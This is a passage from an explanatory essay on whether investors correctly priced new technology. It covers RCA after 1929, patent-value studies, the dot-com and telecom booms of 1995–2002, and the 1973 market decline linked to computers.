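Common shareholders made a loss in 1931 because preferred shareholders have first claim on the profit. Earnings per share also fell further than total profit because RCA issued many new shares in 1930, when it took over General Electric's and Westinghouse's radio factories. Common shareholders finally received a 20-cent dividend in December 1937. That year *Time* wrote that critics of American capitalism often cited RCA's shares as a glaring example.

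Radio itself spread quickly in those years, from about 40% of American homes in 1930 to more than 80% in 1940, according to the census. Investors in RCA had also backed a strong company. RCA survived to become a leader in television, while Kolster Radio, which made receiving sets, rose from $10 to $95 a share between 1927 and 1929 and filed for bankruptcy in 1930.

That leaves two of the four possible errors, timing and the share of value that becomes profit. The Depression hit RCA's sales hard, and few people saw it coming. But if the profits had merely been late, patient shareholders would eventually have done well. General Electric bought RCA in 1986 for $66.50 a share. RCA's stock had split three for one since 1929, so this was about $200 for each 1929 share. Someone who bought at the 1929 peak would have made only about 1% a year over 57 years, plus dividends.

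Suppose a buyer at the peak price wanted 8% a year, expected no dividends for ten years, and then hoped to sell at 15 times earnings. By a rough calculation, RCA would have had to earn about $16.50 a share by 1939, or $109 million in all. At its 1929 profit margin, that would have taken about $1.2 billion of yearly revenue, nearly one and a half times what the whole country had just spent on radio equipment. A higher margin would have reduced the revenue needed, but RCA had already licensed 36 other companies to make receivers, and in 1930 the Department of Justice brought antitrust charges against it and its owners.

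This doesn't prove that the price was a mistake in 1929. Radio sales had grown fourteenfold in seven years, and on the 1928 figures RCA's earnings per share needed to grow only about fivefold in ten. Investors also had little information. In early 1930 RCA got the Stock Exchange's permission not to publish first-quarter earnings, as *Time* reported in *No Radio Report*. RCA's president, David Sarnoff, wrote in the company's *The Radio Decade* (1930) that trying to forecast radio's next ten years would be fruitless, though anyone who had paid $114.75 for a share had implicitly made such a forecast.

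### Patents in the boom and the crash

Irving Fisher, a Yale economist, defended share prices both just before the 1929 crash and after it, partly because of the pace of invention. Fisher's *The Stock Market Crash – and After* (1930) quotes the commissioner of patents as saying that the United States had granted more patents in the previous ten years than in the century up to 1889. This count is weak evidence that share prices were justified, because most patents are worth almost nothing and a few are worth a fortune. A better test is whether investors paid more for the valuable ones.

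*Does Innovation Cause Stock Market Runups?* (Nicholas, 2008) examined this for American companies between 1910 and 1939. Nicholas matched patents to listed companies by hand, including 9,707 granted from 1926 to 1929 and 32,778 from the 1930s, and used later citations to judge their quality. Patents cite the earlier patents they build on, so a heavily cited invention has probably influenced later ones. A company's knowledge capital can be measured by adding up its patents, with more weight on the heavily cited ones.

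The next step was to compare this measure with Tobin's q, the ratio of a company's market value to the cost of its physical assets. Suppose two companies each own $100 million of factories, but investors value one at $120 million and the other at $150 million. If companies with better patents consistently have higher ratios, the difference gives an estimate of how much investors pay for knowledge.

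Investors paid significantly more for companies' patented inventions in the 1920s than in the 1910s, and they responded to the quality of the inventions. This is impressive because patents did not officially list citations until 1947, and an investor in 1928 could not know whether engineers would still be building on an invention decades later. Nicholas concludes that innovation was an important driver of the rise in share prices in the late 1920s.

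Nicholas found no significant change after the crash in how investors valued patents relative to factories. If investors had been especially deluded about new technology, the value of patents would probably have fallen further than that of factories. Instead, investors marked down everything, which suggests the Depression or a higher discount rate more than a sudden loss of faith in inventions. RCA's stock fell much further than the market, but Nicholas's result is an average over many companies.

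High-technology companies accumulated many influential patents during the recovery, but for most of the 1930s their shares did not significantly outperform those of low-technology companies. So investors apparently did not undervalue knowledge capital after the crash, either.

### How to infer a patent's value from a share price

Tobin's q can show what a company's patents are worth together but not what any single patent is worth. *Technological Innovation, Resource Allocation, and Growth* (Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2017) introduced a method for valuing individual patents, using an event study with a statistical filter added, and applied it to 1,801,879 American patents granted between 1926 and 2010.

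The US Patent Office issues patents on Tuesdays and publishes the list the same day. Kogan and colleagues take the company's share return from that Tuesday to Thursday and subtract the return on the whole market. The result, R, combines the effect of the patent, v, with the effect of all other news about the company, ε:

R = v + ε

Other news can be good or bad, so they assume that ε follows a normal distribution around zero. They assume that a patent cannot be worth less than nothing, so v follows the positive half of a normal distribution. They then need to know how much of the movement in R comes from patents. Returns are slightly more volatile in weeks when a company receives a patent, and from the difference they estimate that δ, the patent's part of the variance, is only about 1.45%. The best estimate of the patent's effect is then

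E[v | R] = δR + √δ × σ × φ(z)/(1 − Φ(z)), where z = −√δ × R/σ

Here σ is the usual size of the other news, and φ and Φ are the density and cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution. The last step turns this percentage into dollars:

Value of patent = E[v | R] × M/(N × (1 − π))

M is the company's market value the day before, and N is the number of patents it received that day. The term π adjusts for what investors already expected. About 56% of applications succeed, so the share price should already include 56% of the patent's value, and the grant adds only the remaining 44%. Dividing that gain by 0.44 gives the patent's full value.

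Kogan and colleagues estimate that the median patent is worth $3.2 million in 1982 dollars and the mean $10.4 million, while the top 1% are each worth more than $121 million. They admit that the average seems rather high. In a survey of the inventors of 7,752 European patents, about 68% of the patents had a minimum selling price below €1 million.

Sometimes the market's reaction is obvious without any filter. Genex, a small biotechnology company, rose 67% more than the market in the three days after it received a patent on a type of engineered protein in August 1990. Later patents cited the Genex patent 775 times, and another company bought Genex the following year, reportedly to get the technology. Amazon's market value rose 34%, or $900 million, in the two days after it received a patent in November 2001 on recommending products based on customers' shopping carts.

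Across the whole sample, patents with higher estimated values later receive more citations. To check that this was not due to chance, Kogan and colleagues gave every patent a random false date within the same year and repeated the calculation 500 times. The false dates produced no relationship on average, so investors evidently knew something about which patents would matter.

It is less clear how much investors knew. A patent with one more citation has an estimated value 0.1% to 3.2% higher. The low figure comes from comparing patents that the same company received in the same year, which is the fairest test of whether investors can tell one invention from another. The higher figures arise partly because large companies receive both higher estimates and more citations.

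The filter also limits what a single estimate can show. If a company's other news typically moves its shares by 4% over three days, and the shares jump 10% when it receives a patent, the formula attributes about 0.44% of the company's value to the patent. If the shares fall 10% instead, it still attributes about 0.34%. The estimate therefore depends mostly on the company's size and volatility, and only a little on how investors reacted that week.

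*Revisiting Stock Market Signals as a Lens for Patent Valuation* (Arora, Belenzon and colleagues, 2026) analyses this problem formally and finds that the method tends to undervalue the best patents and overvalue the weakest. The method also assumes that the values of all a company's patents come from the same distribution, which makes its estimates unsuitable for comparing types of patent, such as science-based patents with others. When Arora and colleagues made that comparison using raw share returns and a modified filter, they found that science-based patents were worth more, by a larger margin than the original estimates implied. They consider the original values sound for studying what happens after a patent, provided researchers correct the margins of error.

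### What citations leave out

Citations are an imperfect check on prices because they mostly measure an invention's influence on other inventors, while shareholders care about profit. A brilliant invention can earn the patent's owner nothing, and a patent on a small technical advance can be very valuable if it keeps competitors out of a market.

In 2001 IBM received a patent for a system that lets airline passengers reserve a place in the queue for the toilet. Its 21 citations put it in the top fifth of that year's patents. IBM's shares slipped slightly in the three days after the grant, with no unusual trading, and the company later stopped paying to keep the patent in force. Investors' lack of interest was a better guide to the patent's commercial value than its citation count.

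Citations also take years to accumulate, and a quarter of the patents in Kogan and colleagues' sample have one or none. Kogan and colleagues discuss a study by the economists David Abrams, Ufuk Akcigit and Jillian Popadak, which used confidential data on licensing revenue. It found that a patent's value rises with citations up to a point and then falls, perhaps because companies take out some patents mainly to block rivals.

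A better test is whether the estimated values predict how the companies later perform. A company's profits are about 4.6% higher five years after its patent output rises by one standard deviation on this measure, and about 3.8% lower when its competitors' output rises by as much. Citation counts also predict a company's own growth, though less strongly, but they don't predict the harm to competitors. Share prices apparently contain information that citations lack about who will profit from an invention.

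### The research records that investors overlooked

Investors are worse at judging research that has not yet produced anything. Cohen, Diether and Malloy (2013) found in *Misvaluing Innovation* that two companies can spend the same on research and development but have very different prospects, and that their past records show which has the better prospects.

For each company and year, Cohen and colleagues used the previous eight years of accounts to measure how strongly sales growth followed research spending one, two, three, four and five years earlier. They averaged the five results to get the company's "ability". The measure is noisy because it uses so few data points, but companies' scores persist. A company in the top fifth has a 70% chance of staying there the next year, compared with 54% in simulations using random numbers.

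They then followed the shares of companies that spent heavily on research relative to their sales. From 1980 to 2009, shares of the high-ability companies in this group beat those of the low-ability ones by 0.93% a month, or about 11% a year, after adjusting for four standard factors that help explain share returns, such as company size and recent price movements. Neither high ability nor high spending predicted returns on its own. The able companies that spent heavily also later produced more patents, citations and new products. Their shares made most of their gains in the first year and did not fall back afterwards, as they would have if buyers had simply been too enthusiastic.

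The evidence for the 11% yearly gap is weaker than its size suggests. The group of able, high-spending companies contained only about ten shares in an average month, worth 0.71% of the market. A looser definition with 29 shares gives a smaller but statistically stronger gap of 0.55% a month. The main gap was 0.46% a month in the 1980s, too small to distinguish from chance, then 1.15% in the 1990s and 1.42% in the 2000s. Cohen and colleagues also found gaps of 1.06% a month in Britain, 0.37% in Japan and 0.34% in Germany.

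Findings of this kind are unlikely to be simple errors. Chen and Zimmermann (2021), in *Open Source Cross-Sectional Asset Pricing*, rebuilt 161 patterns in share returns that were clearly significant in the original papers, and 98% of them held up. But a real pattern is not necessarily a mispricing. Goyal and Wahal (2023), in *R&D, Expected Profitability, and Expected Returns*, argue that Cohen and colleagues, like most researchers in this field, left out expected profitability. Profitable companies tend to earn higher returns whether or not they do research. In data from 1975 to 2021, companies with high research spending earned about 2 to 4% a year more than standard models predict, but the excess disappeared once Goyal and Wahal measured profitability in cash terms.

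This objection weakens the claim that investors undervalue research in general more than it weakens Cohen and colleagues' narrower one. They compare two groups that both spend heavily, so high spending can't explain the gap in returns. The able group may still have been more profitable, and then we would need to know why shares in profitable companies return more, which is the joint hypothesis problem again. Investors do seem to have overlooked something in these records, though probably not enough to account for the full 11% a year.

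### Ranking inventions and pricing a boom

Suppose three patents are worth $1 million, $5 million and $50 million, and excited investors pay twice what each is worth. They have ranked the patents correctly but overpaid for all of them.

Most of the evidence that investors understand innovation would not reveal this kind of error. Kogan and colleagues compare each patent with others from the same year, so if investors had doubled the price of every patent in 1929, the link between price and citations would be just as strong. Nicholas compares the price of knowledge with the price of factories, so his method would miss any overpricing that affected both equally.

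Haddad, Ho and Loualiche (2022), in *Bubbles and the Value of Innovation*, used over a million patents to test more directly whether prices were at the right level. During bubbles, an innovation raised its creator's share price by 40% more than later results justified. Competitors' shares hardly moved, even though the innovation later reduced their profits.

They attribute both findings to disagreement about which companies will succeed. If ten companies compete for a market that only one can win, their chances must add up to 100%. But if each company's shares belong to the people who believe in it most, and those people all put its chance at 30%, the chances built into the ten share prices add up to 300%. News of a rival's invention doesn't worry these shareholders much, because they expect their own company to win anyway. Sceptics could correct the prices by selling short, but they would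 have to bet against the whole industry and withstand any losses until the boom ended.

Investors can therefore judge inventions well and still lose money on nearly all of them. Someone who bought RCA instead of Kolster Radio in September 1929 picked the better company but had to wait until 1966 for the share price to recover.

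## Internet and telecom companies, 1995–2002

Most accounts date the internet boom from August 1995, when shares in Netscape, the maker of an early web browser, went on sale at $28 and ended their first day at $58.25. In December 1996 Alan Greenspan, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, publicly asked whether "irrational exuberance" had pushed share prices too high. Shares rose another 105% over the next four years (Colvin, 2025, *Back in the ’90s a Fed chief warned about ‘irrational exuberance’*).

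The Nasdaq Composite, an index of the exchange where most young technology companies listed their shares, rose from 1,114 in August 1996 to 5,048.62 on March 10, 2000. By October 2002 it had fallen nearly 78%, back to 1,114 (Kiplinger, 2026). That was lower than on the day of Greenspan's speech, but anyone who had shorted the index after it would first have faced more than three years of growing losses.

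Ofek and Richardson's *DotCom Mania* tracked about 400 internet companies. Their shares rose more than tenfold between early 1998 and February 2000, when the companies made up 6% of the value of the American stock market and 20% of its trading. The shares had lost the whole gain by the end of 2000, although the internet kept spreading.

### Palm and 3Com

Some prices in this period were wrong by simple arithmetic. 3Com, a profitable maker of networking equipment, owned Palm, which made hand-held computers. On March 2, 2000, 3Com sold about 5% of Palm to the public and said it would give the rest to its own shareholders before the end of the year, at about 1.525 Palm shares for each 3Com share. A 3Com share should therefore have been worth at least 1.525 times as much as a Palm share, because the rest of 3Com, which included more than $10 a share in cash and securities, could not be worth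 less than zero.

Lamont and Thaler (2003), in *Can the Market Add and Subtract?*, worked out what the prices implied at the end of Palm's first day of trading:

- Palm shares due to the owner of one 3Com share: 1.525 × $95.06 = $144.97
- Price of one 3Com share: $81.81
- Implied value of the rest of 3Com: −$63.16 a share, or about −$22 billion in all

*The Wall Street Journal* and *The New York Times* explained the anomaly the next day, but it lasted for more than two months. Palm stock bought on the first day had lost 61% by July, when 3Com distributed its Palm shares, while 3Com stock bought the same day had lost 17%.

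Lamont and Thaler avoided the joint hypothesis problem because investors could buy the same Palm share at two prices. They searched for every similar case from 1995 to 2000 and found 18 companies that had sold less than a fifth of a subsidiary and promised the rest to their shareholders. For six of them, all technology companies, share prices at some point clearly implied a negative value for the company excluding its stake in the subsidiary.

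| Parent and subsidiary | Lowest value of the rest of the parent, relative to the parent's share price | Trading day on which it turned positive | Parent's return minus subsidiary's return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creative Computers, UBID | −137% | 114 | 47 points |
| HNC Software, Retek | −56% | 50 | 13 points |
| Daisytek, PFSWeb | −63% | 82 | 31 points |
| Metamor Worldwide, Xpedior | −19% | 5 | 41 points |
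| 3Com, Palm | −77% | 48 | 44 points |
| Methode Electronics, Stratos Lightwave | −39% | 133 | 20 points |

The last column gives the profit on paper from buying the parent and selling the subsidiary short. It covers the period from the first day of negative value until just before the handover or, for Xpedior, until another company had finished taking over Metamor. Few traders could earn this profit, however wrong the price was, because they could find hardly any Palm shares to borrow. Only 5% of Palm's shares were trading, and the *Journal* reported that the brokers and institutions holding most of those had generally agreed not to lend them right away.

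Limits on short selling explain why traders didn't correct Palm's price, but not why investors held up to $2.5 billion of Palm shares that they could have had more cheaply by buying 3Com. Lamont and Thaler call these investors irrational, using the word loosely to include the badly informed. The sums were tiny next to the Nasdaq's total value of more than $5 trillion, and the method can't show whether a company like Cisco was overpriced. But it detects only errors large enough to imply a negative value for the parent company's other businesses, so smaller errors were probably more common.

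Investors also bid up companies for adopting internet names. *A Rose.com by Any Other Name* (Cooper, Dimitrov and Rau, 2001), an event study, found that when companies announced new ".com"-style names, their shares gained about 74% more than normal over the ten days around the announcement. The gain was about the same whether or not a company did much business on the internet, which suggests that investors were not just responding to a new business plan. It also showed no sign of fading, but the companies changed their names in 1998 and 1999, when enthusiasm for the internet was still growing.

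### Short selling and lock-ups

Ofek and Richardson argue that the problem behind Palm's price affected the whole internet sector. Pessimists had trouble borrowing shares to sell short, so prices mostly reflected what the optimists thought.

Ofek and Richardson offer three kinds of evidence from February 2000 that internet shares were hard to short. Short sellers had borrowed and sold 2.8% of the average internet company's shares, compared with 1.8% for other companies. They also earned less interest on the cash they deposited with lenders of internet shares, 4.3% a year against 5.4% for other shares, which usually means that shares are hard to borrow. The third kind of evidence comes from options. A trader can copy a share by combining a bond with two options, one to buy the share and one to sell it. If the share costs more than its copy, traders will normally short the share and buy the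 copy until the gap closes. Internet shares cost more than their copies in 36% of the cases checked, compared with 24% for other shares.

These differences are significant but fairly small. Losing an extra percentage point of interest a year would hardly deter someone who expected a price to halve. Ofek and Richardson reply that the lower rate matters mainly as a sign that there were no more shares to borrow. But they concede that pessimists could also have used options and index futures, and they leave open why this didn't bring prices down.

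Their most original evidence concerns lock-ups. A company that goes public usually sells only 15 to 20% of its shares, and its founders, employees and early backers agree not to sell theirs for a set period, typically six months. Everyone knows when the lock-up will end, so in an efficient market the price should not fall on that date. But the shares of 305 newly listed internet companies fell 5.3% relative to other internet shares over the eleven days up to the end of the lock-up, and another 3.3% over the next ten. The average number of insiders selling in each company rose from about 0.8 in the month before the lock-up ended to about 4 a month afterwards.

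Ofek and Richardson also report that, before the crash, lock-ups led to a longer-term decline of about 35%. Only 9 percentage points of this came from the drop around the date the lock-up ended. The other 26 are lost outperformance, because the shares had been beating the internet index by 0.23% a day before that date and only kept pace with it over the following six months.

By the summer of 2000, insiders had become free to sell almost $300 billion of internet shares. Ofek and Richardson think these potential sellers helped burst the bubble. Their index of internet shares fell from 1,030 to 430 between March 1 and April 30, just as many of the lock-ups that had barred insiders from selling were ending. The timing fits their explanation, but so many companies had gone public in 1999 that a crash in spring 2000 would have coincided with the end of their lock-ups whatever its cause.

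### Why hedge funds bought

Hedge funds seemed the investors most likely to correct internet prices, because they can sell short, borrow money and move quickly. Brunnermeier and Nagel (2004), in *Hedge Funds and the Technology Bubble*, collected the quarterly shareholdings that 53 hedge fund managers reported to the Securities and Exchange Commission from 1998 to 2000. They defined technology shares as the fifth of Nasdaq companies with the highest prices relative to their sales. These shares quadrupled in price in about two years and accounted for most of the Nasdaq's rise and fall.

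When the Nasdaq peaked in March 2000, the funds had 31% of their share portfolios in technology, compared with 21% for the whole market. They had bought most aggressively in the third quarter of 1999, raising the proportion from 16% to 29%.

The filings omit short positions, so the funds might have been making bets against technology that don't appear there. To check this, Brunnermeier and Nagel examined how hedge funds' returns moved with the market and with technology shares. The funds had sold some shares short, but mostly to protect themselves against a fall in the whole market. After allowing for this, the largest funds were even more exposed to technology than their filings suggested. Only specialist short sellers, who managed about 0.3% of hedge fund money, were betting specifically against technology shares, and they didn't start until after July 1999.

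Many of these managers seem to have known that prices were too high. They owned an average of 0.54% of a technology company one quarter before its shares peaked, 0.40% at the end of the peak quarter, and later about half the original stake. Their technology holdings beat similar shares by about 4.5% a quarter, while their other holdings did no better than average. Stanley Druckenmiller, then chief investment officer of Soros Fund Management, admitted in 1999 that the firm had been "too early in calling the bursting of the internet bubble".

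Investors can have good reason to hold a share they know is overpriced. Suppose technology shares are rising 8% a month and will lose half their value when the crash comes. Holding them for another month is profitable on average if the chance of a crash that month is below about 14%. No single fund could cause the crash, since even the largest rarely had more than $20 billion. In a model by Brunnermeier and the economist Dilip Abreu, the boom ends only when enough informed investors sell at about the same time. None of them knows when the others will sell, so each keeps holding for a while.

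Tiger Management, run by Julian Robertson, sold nearly all its technology shares in 1999. Technology shares then almost doubled between the end of September 1999 and February 2000. Clients withdrew about a quarter of the money in one of Tiger's main funds in the last three months of 1999 alone, and Robertson announced in March 2000 that Tiger would close, just as technology shares began to fall. Shleifer and Vishny had predicted almost exactly this sequence in 1997. By contrast, George Soros's firm raised its technology holdings from less than 20% to about 60% in one quarter of 1999 and attracted new money. It was still heavily invested when prices fell, and clients then withdrew money from it too, but the firm survived.

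The evidence that hedge funds had skill covers only twelve quarters, and the 4.5% figure is only weakly statistically significant. The funds in the sample also owned just 0.3% of American shares, so they can't have driven the boom alone. Larger investors were buying too. *Who Drove and Burst the Tech Bubble?* (Griffin, Harris and colleagues, 2011) found that institutions bought more of the new supply of technology shares than individuals did from 1997 to March 2000. Institutions then sold, while individuals, especially customers of discount brokers, bought even faster.

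This complicates Ofek and Richardson's account, in which enthusiastic amateurs drove prices up despite professionals' doubts. In their data, institutions did own a smaller share of the typical internet company than of other companies (26% against 40%). But much of the money that pushed prices up came from professionals, and not all of them bought knowing that prices were too high. Greenwood and Nagel, in *Inexperienced Investors and Bubbles*, found that younger mutual fund managers held more technology shares around the peak than older ones. The younger managers also bought after prices rose and sold after they fell, which looks more like inexperience than strategy.

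### The case that prices were reasonable

Ofek and Richardson, as summarised by Brunnermeier and Nagel, calculated that internet share prices were justified only if earnings grew by about 3,000% in ten years, or 41% a year. The calculation assumed that the companies already had the profit margins of established firms and that investors required no return on their investment. Pástor and Veronesi responded in *Was there a Nasdaq bubble in the late 1990s?* (2006) that there was "not necessarily" a bubble.

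Pástor and Veronesi object that the calculation treats future growth as a known number. Suppose a share will pay a dividend D next year, the dividend will grow at a rate g forever, and investors use a discount rate r. The share's price is then

P = D/(r − g)

As g approaches r, the price rises faster and faster, so uncertainty about g raises the average price, much as it does for the small firms in Pástor and Veronesi's 2009 model. In the working-paper version, Pástor and Veronesi (2004) give the example of a share that sells for 50 times its next dividend when r is 20%. That price requires growth of 18% a year if investors are certain about growth, but an average of only 13.06% if their uncertainty has a standard deviation of 4 percentage points.

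The valuation in this example also depends heavily on extreme outcomes. The possible growth rates range from about 6.1% to 19.99%, just below the discount rate. If growth were certain to be 13.06%, the share would be worth only about 14 times its dividend instead of 50. About 31 of that 50 comes from the 7% chance that dividends will grow by more than 19% a year forever, which no company could achieve.

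This formula doesn't suit young technology companies, many of which pay no dividends, so Pástor and Veronesi use a different one for their main calculation. It relates a company's market value to its book value, the accounting value of what its shareholders own. It assumes that profitability varies around an average that investors don't know, and that strong competition can arrive at any time and end a company's unusual profits. They solved for how uncertain investors would have to be about that average to justify the Nasdaq's prices on March 10, 2000. To check whether this much uncertainty was plausible, they calculated how volatile share prices would be if investors were that unsure. The result was close to the actual volatility.

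Other evidence supports the same conclusion. In the late 1990s, share prices reacted unusually strongly to earnings reports, companies went public younger, and profitability varied more among Nasdaq companies. Some investors' reasoning was much like the logic of the model. Bill Miller, who managed the Legg Mason Value Trust, said of Amazon in 1999 that "being wrong isn't very costly, and being right has a high payoff".

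The volatility check keeps the argument from being circular, since enough uncertainty could justify almost any price. But it doesn't rule out mispricing, because waves of misplaced enthusiasm would also make prices volatile. The model's assumption about how long high profits last is also generous. Until strong competition arrives, a company's unusual profitability takes 50 years to halve, compared with about three years at the rate Nordhaus estimated for innovators' profits. Pástor and Veronesi claim only that the Nasdaq's level can be explained without irrational investors, and they accept that Palm and the ".com" names look irrational.

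### How many Microsofts?

Eugene Fama defended internet prices with a simpler argument. In a 2002 email quoted in Welch, *An Email Exchange on Efficient Markets*, he asked how many companies like Microsoft it would have taken to justify those prices, and argued that investors could reasonably have expected many such companies. In a 2007 interview for the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis (Clement, *Interview with Eugene Fama*), quoted by the economics blog Marginal Revolution, he recalled estimating that it would have taken "something like 1.4".

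Fama's figure looks low. At the end of February 2000, 320 of the internet companies in Ofek and Richardson's sample were together worth about $1.2 trillion, or 2.6 times Microsoft's value of about $460 billion. They were worth twice as much as Microsoft even at its record value of roughly $600 billion, reached two months earlier. Fama may have had a shorter list of companies in mind. Microsoft was also an expensive company to measure against, since its shares did not return to their 1999 high until 2016.

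Still, 2.6 is not absurd, and it can be checked against later events. At a discount rate of 8%, a group of companies worth $1.2 trillion in early 2000 should have been worth about $8.8 trillion by December 2025, less any payouts to shareholders along the way. By then, four American internet companies alone were worth a little over $8 trillion: Amazon, Alphabet (the parent of Google), Meta (the parent of Facebook) and Netflix.

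Of the four, investors could buy only Amazon in March 2000. Netflix went public in 2002 and Google in 2004. Facebook was founded in 2004 and went public in 2012. The Amazon shares that existed in 2000 were worth about $1.6 trillion by December 2025, less than a fifth of the value the whole group needed. A few other companies from the boom did well, including eBay and the travel site Priceline, now called Booking Holdings, though they were far smaller.

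Investors therefore seem to have been about right on how valuable internet companies would become, but badly wrong about which companies would have that value. Fama could fairly reply that nobody in 2000 could have named Facebook, and that even Google's future business was far from obvious. Odlyzko (2008), in *Technology manias*, recalls that people widely thought online search and online advertising couldn't make money, and quotes Google's founders arguing in 1998 that advertising would bias search engines against their users. But investors could have known that new winners might appear without being able to name them, because starting an internet company was cheap and hundreds had started in the previous five years. Prices that left little room for later entrants were therefore hard to justify even then.

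### The fibre glut

Telecom companies made a different mistake. They overestimated how much data people would send and invested heavily as a result. Odlyzko puts real investment at $10 to $20 billion in the dot-com boom and about $150 billion, roughly 1.5% of GDP, in the American telecom boom. He considers the dot-coms a great success for society because Yahoo alone more than paid for all the failures, but he estimates that most of the roughly $100 billion spent on long-distance fibre-optic cable was wasted.

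Much of this spending rested on the claim that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, or growing more than twelvefold a year. The claim came largely from executives at UUNET, a WorldCom subsidiary that ran one of the biggest internet networks. The US Department of Commerce repeated it in a 1998 report. As late as May 2000, Mike O'Dell of UUNET said in a talk that traffic had grown by a factor of one million from 1993 to 1999 and would grow by a further factor of one million to ten million in the next five years.

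The claim had once been roughly true. Odlyzko and Kerry Coffman, both then at AT&T Labs, estimated that traffic on America's main internet networks grew about tenfold a year in 1995 and 1996, when the web was spreading to the public. They estimated that it then only about doubled each year, from 2,500–4,000 terabytes a month at the end of 1997 to 20,000–35,000 at the end of 2000. Traffic therefore grew about eightfold in those three years, whereas doubling every 100 days would have multiplied it by about 2,000.

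Global Crossing, which was building a worldwide fibre network, told investors that traffic was doubling each year, while WorldCom told them it was growing tenfold a year. Over five years, the first rate multiplies traffic by 32 and the second by 100,000. Both companies were describing the same internet, so investors who compared the claims could have seen that something was wrong. Odlyzko adds that WorldCom told some people that its heavy spending on equipment was over, and others that its network would keep growing tenfold a year.

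This was a mispricing by the definition used here. Odlyzko and Coffman had published their first estimates in 1998, so better figures were available while companies were still raising money to lay cable. As in the Railway Mania, sceptics had concrete numbers and investors took little notice. But railway investors could see the trains, whereas only the network companies knew how much data their cables carried.

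Engineers were also learning to send far more data through each fibre by using many colours of light at once. This raised supply just as demand was falling short of forecasts. In Seattle, 95% of the installed fibre was unused, according to the Vietnamese newspaper Thanh Niên (2026). Prices for carrying data collapsed, and companies that had borrowed to build networks could not pay their debts. Global Crossing, which had spent nearly $15 billion on its network, filed for bankruptcy in January 2002. WorldCom followed in July, after admitting to billions of dollars of false accounting. Its bankruptcy was the largest in American history at the time.

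Traffic that doubles every year will fill a network twenty times too big in a little over four years, if the capacity of each cable stays the same. In practice, filling the networks took longer because capacity kept improving. Most of the builders had too much debt to wait, but the buyers of their networks did not. In 2003 a Singaporean company paid $250 million for 61.5% of the reorganised Global Crossing. Internet users also gained, because the surplus capacity made sending data cheap.

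### Amazon, Cisco and the Nasdaq after the crash

Cisco, which made the equipment that directs internet traffic, was briefly the most valuable company in the world in March 2000, at more than $550 billion. Thanh Niên reports that its shares then lost more than 85% and did not pass their old high until December 2025. The table compares Cisco with Amazon and the Nasdaq index, assuming an investor bought each at its highest closing price of the boom, held it until December 2025 and received no dividends.

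| Holding | Peak | Fall from peak | Back at its peak | Value of $10,000 in December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | December 1999 | 94% | 2009 | About $430,000 |
| Nasdaq Composite | March 2000 | 78% | 2015 | About $47,000 |
| Cisco | March 2000 | More than 85% | December 2025 | About $10,000 |

Investors who bought Cisco shares at the 2000 peak had picked the right industry and one of its strongest companies, but they paid roughly 200 times its yearly profit. That profit grew from $2.7 billion in 2000 to about $10 billion in 2025, which was far too slow to justify the price. By then the shares were back to about their 2000 peak, but consumer prices had risen by about 90%, so these investors had lost nearly half their money in real terms, not counting the dividends Cisco began paying in 2011. The company as a whole was worth a little over $300 billion, still much less than in 2000.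 The share price recovered only because Cisco had bought back so many shares that each remaining one was a claim on a larger part of the company.

The Nasdaq index gained about 6% a year before dividends, roughly the yield available in March 2000 on 30-year Treasury bonds, which carried far less risk. The index did better than most of the companies that were in it at the peak, partly because it dropped those that failed and added newly listed ones such as Google and Facebook.

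Amazon returned more than 15% a year even to someone who bought on the worst possible day, but $10,000 invested that day was worth about $560 in autumn 2001. Investors would also have found it hard to own Amazon without owning many companies that failed. Suppose an investor had put equal amounts into a group of internet companies at their peaks, and each one either did as well as Amazon or lost all its value. To earn 8% a year until the end of 2025, the investor would have needed about one company in six to match Amazon.

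## Established firms overtaken by new technology

Shareholders in an established company have to judge whether and when a new technology will take its business. Some economists credit American investors in the 1970s with foreseeing such losses more than a decade ahead. At Kodak, Nokia and BlackBerry, investors recognised the danger much later, though at two of the three the share price fell well before profits did.

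### Did investors foresee the computer in 1973?

American shares were worth 113% of GDP in 1968 but 45% in 1974, and they stayed near that level for ten years. The price of shares in the S&P 500, an index of large companies, fell from 19.5 times earnings in December 1972 to 7.5 times two years later, according to Jovanovic (2000), in *Technology and the Stock Market*. Hobijn and Jovanovic (2001), in *The Information-Technology Revolution and the Stock Market*, argue that investors were reacting to good news about computers rather than, as many people believe, to the oil shock of late 1973, when the price of oil roughly quadrupled.

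Intel advertised the first microprocessor in late 1971 and had released a second by August 1972. Hobijn and Jovanovic think it was clear by early 1973 that cheap computers would transform business and that large companies would resist them. These companies had few programmers, and their managers had little reason to learn something new. Buying such a company and replacing its managers was difficult and expensive. Most of the companies that would gain from computers were still private or did not exist yet. Microsoft was founded in 1975 and did not sell shares to the public until 1986. Investors therefore lowered their valuations of the companies already on the stock market, and the gains from computers did not appear there until the new companies went public.

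The working-paper version, Hobijn and Jovanovic (2000), models the economy as an orchard. Existing companies are apple trees. News arrives that orange trees will start to bear fruit in T years, and nobody can buy a share in them before then. If oranges will make apples worthless, an apple tree yields only T more years of income. Its value, as a multiple of yearly income, falls from

1/(1 − β) to (1 − βᵀ)/(1 − β)

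Here β is the value today of a dollar due next year. With β at 0.96 and T at 12 years, the multiple falls from 25 to 9.7. That is a drop of 61%, about as much as the American market fell.

However, the established firms did not become worthless. Companies listed in 1972 still made up about half of the market's value 26 years later. If investors had expected these companies to keep half their income after year 12, the same formula would give a fall of only 31%.

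Newcomers did go on to do very well. Relative to GDP, the companies listed in 1972 lost more than half their value within a few years and never fully recovered, while the whole market tripled after 1985. Every generation of companies loses ground to newcomers, so Hobijn and Jovanovic compared the 1972 group with the companies listed in 1948 and 1960. Each group made up about half the market after 26 years, but the 1972 group had started with a larger share and so had lost more.

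None of this shows what investors expected in 1973, because new firms could have thrived after the crash whatever its cause. A better test is whether shares fell furthest in the sectors that computers later changed most. The table gives Hobijn and Jovanovic's figures.

| Sector | Computers and related equipment as share of all equipment | Fall in value of shares, 1972–74 | Fall in value of shares plus debt, 1972–74 | 1972 companies' share of sector's value in 1998 |
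|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | 18% | 45% | 34% | 80% |
| Transport, communications and utilities | 39% | 46% | 19% | 60% |
| Finance, insurance and property | 42% | 50% | 20% | 59% |
| Other services | 42% | 72% | 43% | 22% |

Share prices fit the theory fairly well. Across 52 narrower sectors, shares fell further where companies later used more computers and where newcomers later took more of the market. Together these two measures explain about a fifth of the differences between sectors. But Hobijn and Jovanovic say a proper test should add a company's debt to the value of its shares, and when they do so, the value of manufacturing companies falls further than that of finance or utilities. This makes the pattern across sectors look fragile, although they warn that the debt data mostly cover companies that survived into the 1980s.

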